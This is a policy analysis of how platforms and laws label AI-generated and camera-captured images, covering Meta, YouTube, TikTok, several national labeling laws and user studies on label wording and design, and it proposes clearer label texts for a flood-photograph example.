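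Meta admitted that its labels didn't always match people's expectations, and in July 2024 it changed the wording to "AI info". The new label fits both retouched photographs and wholly synthetic images, so it is rarely false but gives readers very little information.

Meta later began treating the two cases differently. According to its help page, "AI info" appears directly on a post if the file carries a signal that AI created it, and in the post's options menu if the signal indicates only that AI modified it. A photographer who used AI to remove a speck of dust therefore avoids a label on the post itself. But an edit that changes the meaning of a picture can produce the same signal as one that doesn't. If somebody used AI to erase the baton from a photograph of a police officer beating a protester, the "AI info" could also end up in the menu.

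Complaints about Instagram's AI labels returned in September 2026. *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes photographs that were labeled "AI Content" after people used the background remover in Canva, a design program, and AI-generated images that went unlabeled. *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, gives a similar account.

gen-ai.news counts background removal as an ordinary, non-generative technique. But MiniMatters' *YouTube AI Content Labeling Update in May 2026* (2026), a guide from a video production company, lists it among the editing jobs that AI now does. They can both be right, because a program can use AI to find the outline of a person without generating anything the viewer sees. "AI was used" and "AI made part of this picture" are different claims, and a label that just mentions AI could mean either. Digital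 Camera World's *This optional Instagram “AI creator” label* asks platforms to spell out what they consider AI-generated, which would at least let photographers know what to expect.

### What a viewer sees in December 2026

On 2 December Meta announced that people must label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. Its earlier requirement did not cover images. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta will limit the reach of realistic AI content it finds unlabeled and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly post it. Obviously unreal content and minimally edited images are exempt.

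Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right", and in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, Hutchinson (2026) expects that stricter enforcement could bring more false positives. Meta's remedy may add to the incorrect labels. A creator whose post has lost its reach can either declare that AI made it or ask for a review. A photographer with a genuine photo of breaking news might falsely declare that AI made it because that seems quicker than a review. The photo would then carry an incorrect label based on the photographer's own declaration.

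YouTube also changed its labels in May 2026. The old ones said "Altered or synthetic content", and on most videos viewers had to open the description to see them. The new label, as MiniMatters transcribes it, is an information icon and the letters "AI". Tapping it opens a panel headed "How this was made", which says "Made with AI" and, underneath, that sounds or visuals "were altered or fully generated". Meta dropped the phrase "Made with AI" in 2024, and YouTube now uses it even for footage that was only altered. Viewers who don't tap the label won't see the line explaining that AI may not have made everything.

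| What the viewer sees | Where | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: "AI info" | On the post | A signal that AI created the file, or the uploader's disclosure |
| Meta: information about AI editing | In the post's options menu | A signal that AI modified the file |
| YouTube: "AI" | Below the player, or on top of a Short | The uploader's disclosure, YouTube's own AI tools, C2PA data, or YouTube's detection systems |
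| YouTube: AI disclosure for animated, unrealistic or slightly altered videos | In the expanded description | Mostly the uploader's disclosure |
| YouTube: "Captured with a camera" | In the expanded description | C2PA data from the recording device, with no edits to sound or visuals |

The two-letter label in the third row can reflect any of four kinds of evidence, and the viewer can't tell which. YouTube tells the uploader a little more by sending a notification when it adds a label automatically.

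Uploaders can also overrule some of this evidence. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* explains that they can usually correct a mistaken automatic label by answering "No" to the question about AI use. They can't do so if the video came from YouTube's AI tools, contains C2PA metadata, or was labeled after a manual review. The C2PA exception is worded broadly enough to include metadata from an ordinary camera, but YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) limits it to metadata indicating that a video was fully AI-generated. These rules weigh the signals roughly correctly, since a detector's guess is easier to dispute than signed metadata from the tool that made the video. They also let a dishonest uploader remove a label based on a detector's guess, at least until YouTube reviews the video or penalizes the account.

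TikTok has made it clearer who applied the label. It has used "Creator labeled as AI-generated" when the uploader disclosed AI use and "AI-generated" when TikTok added the label itself. YouTube can name the authority behind a Content Credential in a line beginning "Info from", but users have to expand the description to see it. Young and colleagues found in their one-image test that LinkedIn displays the credential itself.

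A YouTube video without an AI label may still have been made with AI. Creators don't have to disclose AI scripts, beauty filters, clones of their own voice, or AI sharpening and repair of footage, as long as the change couldn't mislead viewers about what happened. They do have to disclose a realistic AI scene of hospital workers turning away the sick. So whether a realistic video gets a label depends partly on whether it could deceive somebody, even though the label only describes how the video was made. YouTube's rules therefore help explain why viewers might mistakenly read "AI" as "false".

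"Captured with a camera" means different things on YouTube and Instagram. YouTube requires a recording with no edits to sound or visuals. Instagram uses the phrase for camera pictures with minor edits, according to AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026). YouTube warns that the camera may have filmed a screen showing synthetic content, and that a video without the label hasn't necessarily been altered. Both warnings are on a help page for creators, which few viewers will read.

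### What the laws require

Lawmakers generally give deception as their reason. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, for instance, says that people find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic content from authentic content, and lists misinformation, fraud and impersonation among the dangers. Five sets of rules now shape what people are shown:

| Law | Start date | Who must label content or show its provenance |
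|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Organizations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 for AI companies, 1 January 2027 for large platforms | Large platforms, when a file carries provenance data |
| China's labeling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services and the platforms that distribute content |
| India's amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | AI services and large social media platforms |
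| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Companies that provide AI products and services |

All five are about origin, and none requires anyone to check a caption, so a platform could comply with all of them and still show the Padang photograph captioned "Sumatra, December 2025".

**The European Union.** Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way, and requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. The duty to disclose doesn't apply to people acting privately, so Article 50 doesn't require somebody who posts a fake flood video as a hobby to label it.

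The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear "authentic or truthful". That phrase combines where content came from with whether it is true. An AI image that accurately reconstructs a real flood would falsely appear to be a photograph, but what it shows might be true. A reader who sees the resulting label cannot tell whether the problem is the image's origin or its accuracy.

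A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies comply with the Act. Its first draft, from December 2025, proposed a common icon built around the letters "AI", or a local equivalent such as "KI" in German, and distinguished fully AI-generated content from AI-assisted content. The icon cannot express uncertainty, but this matters less because the person who must add it knows whether they used AI. The draft also proposed that AI companies combine digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark. The Act requires only that marking be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, so the preference for signed metadata comes from the code.

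**California.** The state's law originally covered AI companies, which must put a hidden disclosure in their output, offer users the option of a visible one, and provide a free tool that checks for their marks. A 2025 amendment postponed these duties from January to August 2026 and extended the law to platforms with more than two million monthly users. From January 2027, these platforms must check the files they distribute for provenance data, tell users when the data reliably indicate that AI generated or substantially altered the content or that a camera captured it, and let users inspect the details. Where technically feasible, they must also not knowingly remove the data.

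This is the only one of the five laws that requires platforms to give users evidence they can examine themselves. For the Padang photograph, the details might include the date that shows the caption is false. The law also requires platforms to tell users whether a digital signature is available, which helps users distinguish signed records from metadata that anybody can edit. But an available signature can be worthless, as it was on Horshack's picture of the pug. The duty also covers only data found in the file, so it doesn't help with a picture that has already lost its record elsewhere.

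China's measures are the only ones of the five that build uncertainty into the label. If a file's metadata identify it as AI-generated, the platform must label it as AI-generated. If the metadata don't but the uploader declares AI use, the label reads that the content may be AI-generated. If neither applies but the platform detects a visible mark or other traces of AI, the label reads "suspected".

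Three levels are better than one, but an uploader's admission should arguably rank above an AI tag in the metadata. People seldom have a reason to claim falsely that AI made their picture, so an admission is usually good evidence. Metadata is weaker evidence because the measures don't require it to be signed. Somebody could discredit a genuine photograph by adding an AI tag to a copy and posting it, and the platform would then have to apply the label that indicates the most certainty. The measures forbid forging labels, which might deter some people, but viewers still have no way to spot a forgery.

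India's final labeling rules kept the draft's requirement that platforms ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and check their answers, but dropped a proposal that the label cover at least 10% of the picture. If the uploader's answer or the platform's check confirms that content is synthetic, the platform must label it prominently. The rules provide no wording for uncertain results, such as a 70% likelihood that content is synthetic. A platform that knowingly allows unlabeled synthetic content can lose its legal protection for what users post, so it has a reason to label doubtful cases as AI. The rules also call for permanent metadata or a similar mechanism where feasible, but don't require anyone to sign it.

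South Korean law requires companies that provide AI to tell people when output is AI-generated, and to make this clearly recognizable when the output could pass for real. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. Like the European icon, the notice comes from a party that knows whether the content is AI-generated, so it needs little hedging. But the duty doesn't extend to an ordinary user who crops out the notice and reposts the clip.

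### Microsoft's objection

Microsoft supports provenance technology and sells AI tools that these laws cover, so it has an interest in how lawmakers write the laws, but its criticism is still worth taking seriously. Young and colleagues point out that laws taking effect in 2026 will make these methods widespread before regulators finish defining the requirements, and that how companies implement the methods and display the results will determine how reliable the indicators are. They want policymakers to promote methods that are ready for use and to require more only as the technology improves.

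Young and colleagues' main worry about display is that platforms will present weak evidence as if it were strong. A law that requires only "metadata" doesn't distinguish a C2PA manifest from an unsigned tag in a standard format, such as Exif or IPTC. Meta has said it looks for both C2PA and IPTC data, but its "AI info" label doesn't show which it found. Young and colleagues want platforms to explore ways of distinguishing secure from insecure information, and to mark lower-confidence results clearly if they show them at all.

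Where regulators require visible marks, the report recommends a single standardized mark that people everywhere would interpret the same way, designed on the assumption that attackers will "inevitably" target it. The European icon would provide a common mark within Europe, but it would offer less protection against attackers, since anyone can paste its two letters onto a genuine photograph.

Waiting for better technology would also leave platforms free to decide what viewers see until it arrives. The objection is a better argument for limiting what labels display than for delaying the deadlines. California's law reserves the notice to users for data that reliably indicate a file's origin, and separately requires that people be able to inspect all the available data. A platform could therefore keep an unsigned tag out of its main label, show it in the detailed panel with a warning that anybody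 could have written it, and still meet the January deadline.

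## How should a provenance label be worded and displayed?

A label about origin should use words that people connect with origin. To find those words, Epstein, Fang, Arechar and Rand surveyed more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China in 2023. They assigned each person one of nine terms, such as "AI generated", "synthetic" or "deepfake", then asked them to read descriptions of 20 types of content and decide whether the term applied to each.

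In *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, Eastwood reports that people associated "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made by AI. They associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. "Edited" and "synthetic" didn't clearly suggest either. "Artificial" suggested human involvement to Chinese speakers but automation to speakers of English, Spanish and Portuguese, so translation matters too.

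TikTok (2023) said Rand's research helped guide the design of its "AI-generated" label. The survey supports "AI-generated" as a term, but participants judged descriptions of content, so their answers don't show what they would believe about a post that carried the label.

### Describing the process or warning of harm

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg and colleagues showed each of 7,579 Americans one post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading, and measured how much they believed the post's claim. In the first experiment, with 3,223 people, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "Manipulated" by 0.27, and "False", which mentioned independent fact-checkers, by 0.23. The difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance.

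The second experiment, with 4,356 people, combined a statement about how the image was made, such as "generated using artificial intelligence", with a warning that it "could mislead people". Together, these two statements lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The published estimates imply reductions of about 0.23 for the AI statement alone and 0.21 for the warning alone, so adding the warning to an AI label lowered belief further, but by less than the warning did alone.

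The AI label alone had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post in either experiment. In the first experiment, all three labels that didn't mention AI made people less willing to share. Wittenberg and colleagues conclude that process labels suit a platform that only wants to inform people about origin, and that warnings or combined labels may work better against misinformation.

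That is good advice for a platform with fact-checkers, but a watermark checker can't detect whether a picture misleads anyone. A platform that printed "could mislead people" under every picture with an AI watermark would be making a claim about truth based only on evidence of where the picture came from.

Even without the warning, people can still conclude that a post labeled as AI is misleading. In the second experiment, participants rated the plain AI label as more helpful than the "could mislead" label for understanding whether the content was true or false. The conclusion was right for these posts, which were misleading, but it would often be wrong on a platform where many AI pictures accompany true claims.

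### Icons, position and size

In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) tested ten label designs that varied in tone, icon, color, position and detail. They showed 911 people eight social media pictures in August 2024, four real and four made or altered by AI. A control group saw no labels, and each of the other groups saw one design on all eight pictures, including the real ones.

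All ten designs made people more likely to think the pictures were AI-made. The words "Made with AI" at the bottom of the picture had the largest effect, with an average belief of 3.5 on a five-point scale. People most trusted a detailed Content Credentials description, which scored 3.44, while the least trusted design scored 3.00. Labels made no clear difference to whether people would like, comment on or share a picture. However, the control group had only 81 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

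These results don't establish a best design. The choice among the ten designs explained only about 0.6% of the variation in belief. The designs also differed in several features at once, so we can't tell whether the wording or the position made the difference. The analysis also appears to treat one person's eight ratings as if they came from eight people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

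The trust scores are more informative. Each group saw the same label on real and AI-made pictures, so no label could help anyone tell them apart. Yet average trust was at or above the middle of the scale for every design. Participants had no way to discover that the labels didn't help, and most people who see labels in a feed can't check either, so high trust in a label is poor evidence that it works.

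Users also have to notice the label. *Human or AI*, a Canadian study by the Dais, found that small AI labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. Only a full-screen label that hid the content until the viewer removed it made a significant difference, and no platform used one. Wittenberg and colleagues found effects with a small banner, but each participant saw only one post, and some still said they had missed the banner at first.

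*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that people usually spend less time on each item in a feed than the four seconds its participants had. It also concludes that reporting a label's accuracy and uncertainty may matter more than refining its wording.

A full-screen label gets users' attention but makes mistakes more harmful. If a detector wrongly flagged the villager's video of the Nepal flood, a full-screen label would hide real evidence of a disaster from everyone who didn't tap. Such a label is justified only when the evidence is very strong and a fake could do serious harm.

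Four broader proposals address what a label should reveal. Microsoft's researchers would show the public only the most reliable results, and C2PA would reveal detail in stages. Other researchers have tried summarizing the record as a letter grade. A platform could also state how strong the evidence is, as forensic scientists do.

### Should platforms hide weak results?

Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider displaying only high-confidence results, which require a file to match a signed record exactly. Forensic investigators would still have access to the rest.

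The best argument for this is that weak evidence can support a lie. Suppose the camera that took the Padang photograph had written only an unsigned date into the file. Somebody could change "March 2024" to "December 2025", and a platform that displayed any date it found would appear to confirm the false caption. Under Microsoft's proposal, the platform would show no date. Hiding weak results also avoids the weak evidence effect, in which people treat weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it.

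People also draw conclusions from a missing label. Under Microsoft's proposal, a screenshot of an AI-made flood picture would get no label, even if its watermark was still readable, because the screenshot no longer matches the signed record. Labels on other fakes could then make this one look slightly more genuine, which is known as the implied authenticity effect.

Platforms miss many pictures they could label. LeeYouk cites an audit in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labeled only 61% of test uploads with standard AI signals. If half the pictures in a feed were AI-made and the platform labeled 61% of those and no others, an unlabeled picture would still have a 28% chance of being AI-made.

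Young and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They would let tools show weaker results if the display clearly distinguished them from strong ones. They also suggest that tools might one day need to show that provenance "cannot be asserted", once credentials are so common that people suspect files without them. Today that message would appear on most files, including genuine footage of human rights abuses, and would probably create the suspicion it was meant to prevent.

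The disagreement is easier to resolve if platforms set separate standards for saying that a file hasn't changed and for saying that AI was involved. To say that a file hasn't changed, a platform should require an exact match with a signed record. That standard is stricter than necessary for saying that AI was involved, since a watermark alone can be strong evidence of that. A platform could therefore label the screenshot if tests show few false alarms and nobody has learned to forge the watermark, but it should still hide the unsigned date.

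### Does more detail help?

C2PA's *User Experience Guidance for Implementers* recommends four levels of detail. The right-hand column applies them to the imagined credential on the Padang photograph.

| Level | What people can see | For the Padang photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An icon or short phrase beside the picture | The Content Credentials icon |
| 2 | A short summary, including the signer and any trusted timestamp | The camera maker's name and "March 2024" |
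| 3 | The fuller history, including edits and source files | Any recorded crops or color changes |
| 4 | The full technical record, usually in a separate tool | The certificate, hashes and every assertion |

This arrangement spares most people details they don't want while keeping them available to a journalist who does. The guidance also gives sensible advice on wording. It recommends "Signed by [name]" over technical terms, and labels such as "Recorded by the capture device" and "Entered by the creator" to separate a camera's data from a person's. It criticizes "Made with AI" because the label could mean a wholly generated picture or one with a small AI edit, and discourages "AI-edited" labels that give no verifiable context about what the AI changed.

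For the Padang photograph, though, the date is the most useful fact, and it appears only at the second level. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, an experiment on news images, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues found that only 2% to 6% of participants clicked for an explanation of the label. The participants had less reason to click because they had already seen a detailed version beside the full article, but people scrolling through a feed are probably in more of a hurry.

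C2PA's levels are recommendations, so a platform could move the date to the first level. That would use space on a phone screen and often add nothing, because most people who post old photographs don't claim they are new. A platform could reduce both problems by showing the date only on posts about current events.

Detail can inform people or merely impress them, depending on what it is. In the largest test of Content Credentials, more detailed panels produced more trust, even though the researchers had invented some of the contents. The most trusted design in Gamage and colleagues' experiment was also the most detailed. One viewer in LeeYouk's study didn't know how the detection methods worked but said the result "does appear very confident".

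Other results are more encouraging. In the earlier experiment with a Twitter-like feed, seeing the original pictures helped people reject deceptive composites. LeeYouk cites a study in which detailed disclosures about AI use in news made readers more likely to check sources but lowered trust.

Whether a provenance detail helps readers may depend on whether they can compare it with the post. They can check a caption against a date, or look at the original picture to see what somebody added. Most readers can't use the name of a certificate authority this way, so for them it only makes the panel look official. Details that readers can compare with the post belong near the top, and technical ones belong in the tool for investigators.

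Stating the amount of AI editing could also mislead. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* describes a hypothetical deepfake of an interview with Joe Biden in which AI generated only one word, a profanity. A label reading "1% AI" would be accurate but would make the most important change in the recording sound trivial. C2PA suggests highlighting the altered region or moment, which is better because viewers can judge the change for themselves.

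C2PA needs to clarify its advice on failed checks, because two apps could follow it and treat the same photograph differently. If somebody lightly edits a signed photograph in software that doesn't support Content Credentials, the guidance suggests showing the original record with a warning of "incomplete provenance". But such an edit would normally break the match between the photograph and its hash, and the guidance elsewhere recommends that when this match fails, apps hide the record or tell people they can't view it.

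### One icon for photographs and AI pictures

C2PA recommends the same icon for a camera photograph and an AI-generated picture. This makes sense if people understand the icon as a button that opens a record. They would have only one symbol to learn, and the icon itself wouldn't imply that a picture was real or fake. C2PA also advises against placing the icon on the picture, where a forger could easily imitate it.

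People may misunderstand a provenance icon if they infer its meaning from the pictures where they first see it. If they usually see it under BBC photographs, they may take it to mean that a picture is genuine, and then trust an AI picture that carries it. If they first see it on AI pictures, they may doubt BBC photographs that carry it. Many people also read more into the browser padlock than it meant.

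Some evidence supports both reactions. In the experiment with Norwegian, British and American news readers, the Content Credentials logo slightly raised trust in outlets. In Gamage and colleagues' experiment, the Content Credentials description made people more likely to think that pictures were AI-made. The comparison is only suggestive, because that description contained more than an icon and the survey repeatedly asked about AI.

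A platform can avoid most of this ambiguity by adding words, such as "Camera photo" or "AI-generated image", beside the shared icon. The words take little space, and people don't have to remember what the icon means. Labeling both camera photos and AI-generated images might also make a missing label less ambiguous, but nobody knows whether it would lower confidence in genuine pictures that have no label. The face experiment, which labeled both kinds of image, left that question to future research.

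### Letter grades

Forstner and colleagues designed an "Image Trust Score" that runs from A to E, like the Nutri-Score on European food packaging. They recruited 202 people in the UK and the US and divided them into four groups. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a Content Credentials label, a colored grade or a black-and-white grade. Over three rounds, participants read a news article and then picked the next one from four recommendations, two of which carried the label.

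People rated both versions of the grade more useful than the Content Credentials label for choosing an article, at about 4.4 versus 3.8 on a seven-point scale. They rated the colored version easiest to understand. Ease of understanding is the main attraction of a grade, since almost everyone knows that A is better than E and few people will read a signed history.

The labels applied only to the image, but 44% of the people who saw them thought they indicated how trustworthy the article was. All three labels increased trust in the article, while none clearly increased trust in the image.

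The true rate of misunderstanding may be higher than 44%, because Forstner and colleagues also counted "How trustworthy the image is" and "How much of the picture is real/fake" as correct answers. They intended the grade to summarize the quality of the image's metadata, and an entirely AI-made picture can have excellent metadata. Participants also saw only the grade A, so the study can't show how they would react to a D or whether grades would help them tell good records from bad ones.

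A nutrition grade combines sugar, salt, fiber and other things that all affect how healthy the food is, but integrity, origin and truth don't combine in this way. If the grade measured the quality of the record, an openly AI-made flood picture with a complete signed history would get an A and the Nepalese villager's genuine video would get an E. If it measured the chance that a camera recorded a real event, the AI picture would get an E despite its complete history.

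A short explanation in the label, which Forstner and colleagues recommend, might prevent this confusion, and "Record quality: A" would be more accurate than "Image Trust Score: A". But people would still notice the letter first, and no test has shown that the extra words would correct their first impression. A grade summarizes the wrong things for the public, though it might suit photo editors who need to sort thousands of files and know what it measures.

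### Stating the strength of the evidence

A platform could instead report results as a forensic scientist would, by stating how strongly the evidence supports one origin over another. A watermark match and a detector's estimate would no longer get the same label, and a weak result wouldn't look like a certain one.

LeeYouk's prototype is a step in this direction. Its panel displays the AI detector's confidence and its measured accuracy. LeeYouk tested the detector on 400 pictures, half of them real, which is enough to calculate rough likelihood ratios:

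| AI pictures tested | AI pictures flagged | Real pictures flagged | Ratio for a flag | Ratio for no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully generated | 73% | 3% | 24 | 0.28 |
| Partly edited | 35% | 6% | 6 | 0.69 |

On the European verbal scale, a flag would give "moderate" support for the view that AI generated a whole picture, but only "weak" support for the view that it edited part of one. A single "AI detected" label would hide that difference.

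The numbers are less exact than they look. The detector flagged three of the 100 real pictures in the first row, so the actual false alarm rate could be between about 0.6% and 8.5%. Even if the 73% were exact, the ratio could be from about 9 to 118, which covers three of the scale's phrases. A careful report would have to include that range, and many users would find it useless as a result.

People also don't necessarily adjust their trust when the information is available. In LeeYouk's study, 12 of 15 viewers believed the system could accurately identify AI content, although the detector missed 46% of the AI-made or AI-edited pictures in the tests. Their belief was partly understandable, because the researchers had chosen AI pictures that the detector caught.

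People may also use a score to answer the wrong question. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) compared a plain AI banner with a graded score on passages of text. One participant felt that the banner "seemed like a warning vs being informative", while people used the score as evidence about the passage. This use of the score was reasonable, because one participant described it as a measurement of verified claims. A detector's score doesn't measure verified claims, but readers might use it the same way.

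Supporters of forensic-style reporting can reply that its first users should be journalists, moderators and people who choose to run a checker. These users have a reason to read an explanation and can look for other evidence. The public label could then depend on the ratio without displaying it. For instance, a platform might label a picture only when the ratio for its stated origin is above a threshold.

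Publishing scores could also help attackers evade detection. Suppose a propagandist's fake image scores 0.93 on a detector. They brighten the sky, see the score fall to 0.91, keep the change and try another. If the detector shows only "AI" or "not AI", they can't tell whether the first change helped. Young and colleagues therefore advise companies to withhold confidence scores.

A finer scale can leak more information to an attacker. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit per query, a seven-step verbal scale up to 2.8 bits (log₂ 7), and a score from 0 to 100 up to 6.7 bits. A verbal scale is therefore safer than an exact score but less safe than a yes-or-no answer.

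A public detection tool should publish its error rates but keep its scores for individual files private. Knowing that a detector wrongly flags 3% of real pictures helps readers judge a result, but it doesn't show an attacker whether an edit, such as brightening the sky, fooled the detector. A score for the edited file would show that. Individual scores are also easy to misread, since 0.93 doesn't mean a 93% chance that AI made the picture.

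### Four labels for the flood photograph

The wordings below are the author's proposals, and none of the experiments described here tested them. They cover four hypothetical results for a post that uses the Padang photograph, or an altered copy of it, with the caption "Sumatra, December 2025".

| Result | Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Valid camera credential | "Verified authentic" | "Camera photo from March 2024 or earlier. Caption not checked." |
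| AI watermark found | "Fake: made with AI" | "AI made or edited all or part of this picture. Caption not checked." |
| Conflicting signals | "Authenticated fake" | "Origin unclear. The signals in this file disagree." |
| Nothing found | "No AI detected" | In a feed, no label. In a checker: "No origin information found. This could be a photo or AI-made." |

For a valid camera credential, the wording "Verified authentic" encourages readers to believe the caption. Forstner and colleagues found that 44% of their participants made this mistake, thinking an image label rated the article. A better label shows the date without a click. Adding "or earlier" to the date keeps the label accurate even if somebody replaces the timestamp with a later one.

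The phrase "Caption not checked" directly addresses the confusion between origin and truth. Forensic scientists have similarly recommended stating what a result doesn't mean, but that advice is untested too. The phrase could backfire if people assume the platform has checked the captions of posts without it. Testing for this would require an experiment with true and false captions, shown with and without the phrase.

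The panel behind the label should name the signer and explain that a camera can photograph a screen. It should also mention if the certificate indicates low security, although Young and colleagues note that C2PA has not yet given guidance on displaying security levels.

Suppose a check finds an AI watermark in the flood photograph because somebody used AI to remove a power line. "Fake" would be wrong, because the flood happened, and "Made with AI" would suggest that the whole scene was synthetic. Saying that AI "made or edited all or part" of the image matches what a watermark can establish. It also keeps the term "AI", which the five-country survey found people understand better than "synthetic" or "edited".

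A longer, more qualified label is more accurate, but it might do less to warn people about a picture of a flood that never happened. In Gamage and colleagues' experiment, "Made with AI" produced the strongest belief that AI was involved. If a signed record shows that AI generated the entire picture, the platform should use the shorter "AI-generated image". If the record shows which part AI changed, the panel should highlight that part. The panel should also name the company whose watermark the checker found and give the checker's false alarm rate, if the company has published one.

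A file's provenance signals can conflict. For example, it may have a valid record that lists ordinary edits and no AI, but also an AI company's watermark. Labeling it an "authenticated fake" would overstate this evidence, because the picture could still be a retouched photograph or one with a forged watermark. A better label is neutral about whether the picture is fake, and its panel should list both signals.

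The closest label to "Origin unclear" in the studies above is "Possible AI Involvement", which LeeYouk's prototype showed when its detector flagged a picture whose creator hadn't disclosed AI use. Only 15 viewers saw it. The main risk with "Origin unclear" is that people will read it as "probably fake". In the experiment with the Twitter-like feed, faulty credentials greatly reduced belief in honest news pictures, so a platform should test the label on genuine photographs before using it widely.

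"No AI detected" may reflect only the limits of the tool, even though it sounds reassuring about the picture. With the detector in LeeYouk's study, a clean result would lower the chance that AI had edited a picture from 50% to only 41%.

In a feed, a "nothing found" label would make people suspicious of most genuine photographs. Leaving it out is also a problem, because people may draw wrong conclusions from the missing label and there is no text to correct them. A checking tool, however, should tell users when it finds nothing, because they have asked it to check. It should also list the signals it looked for, so that a user who sees only "Google watermark" on the list knows that the picture could have come from another company's AI.
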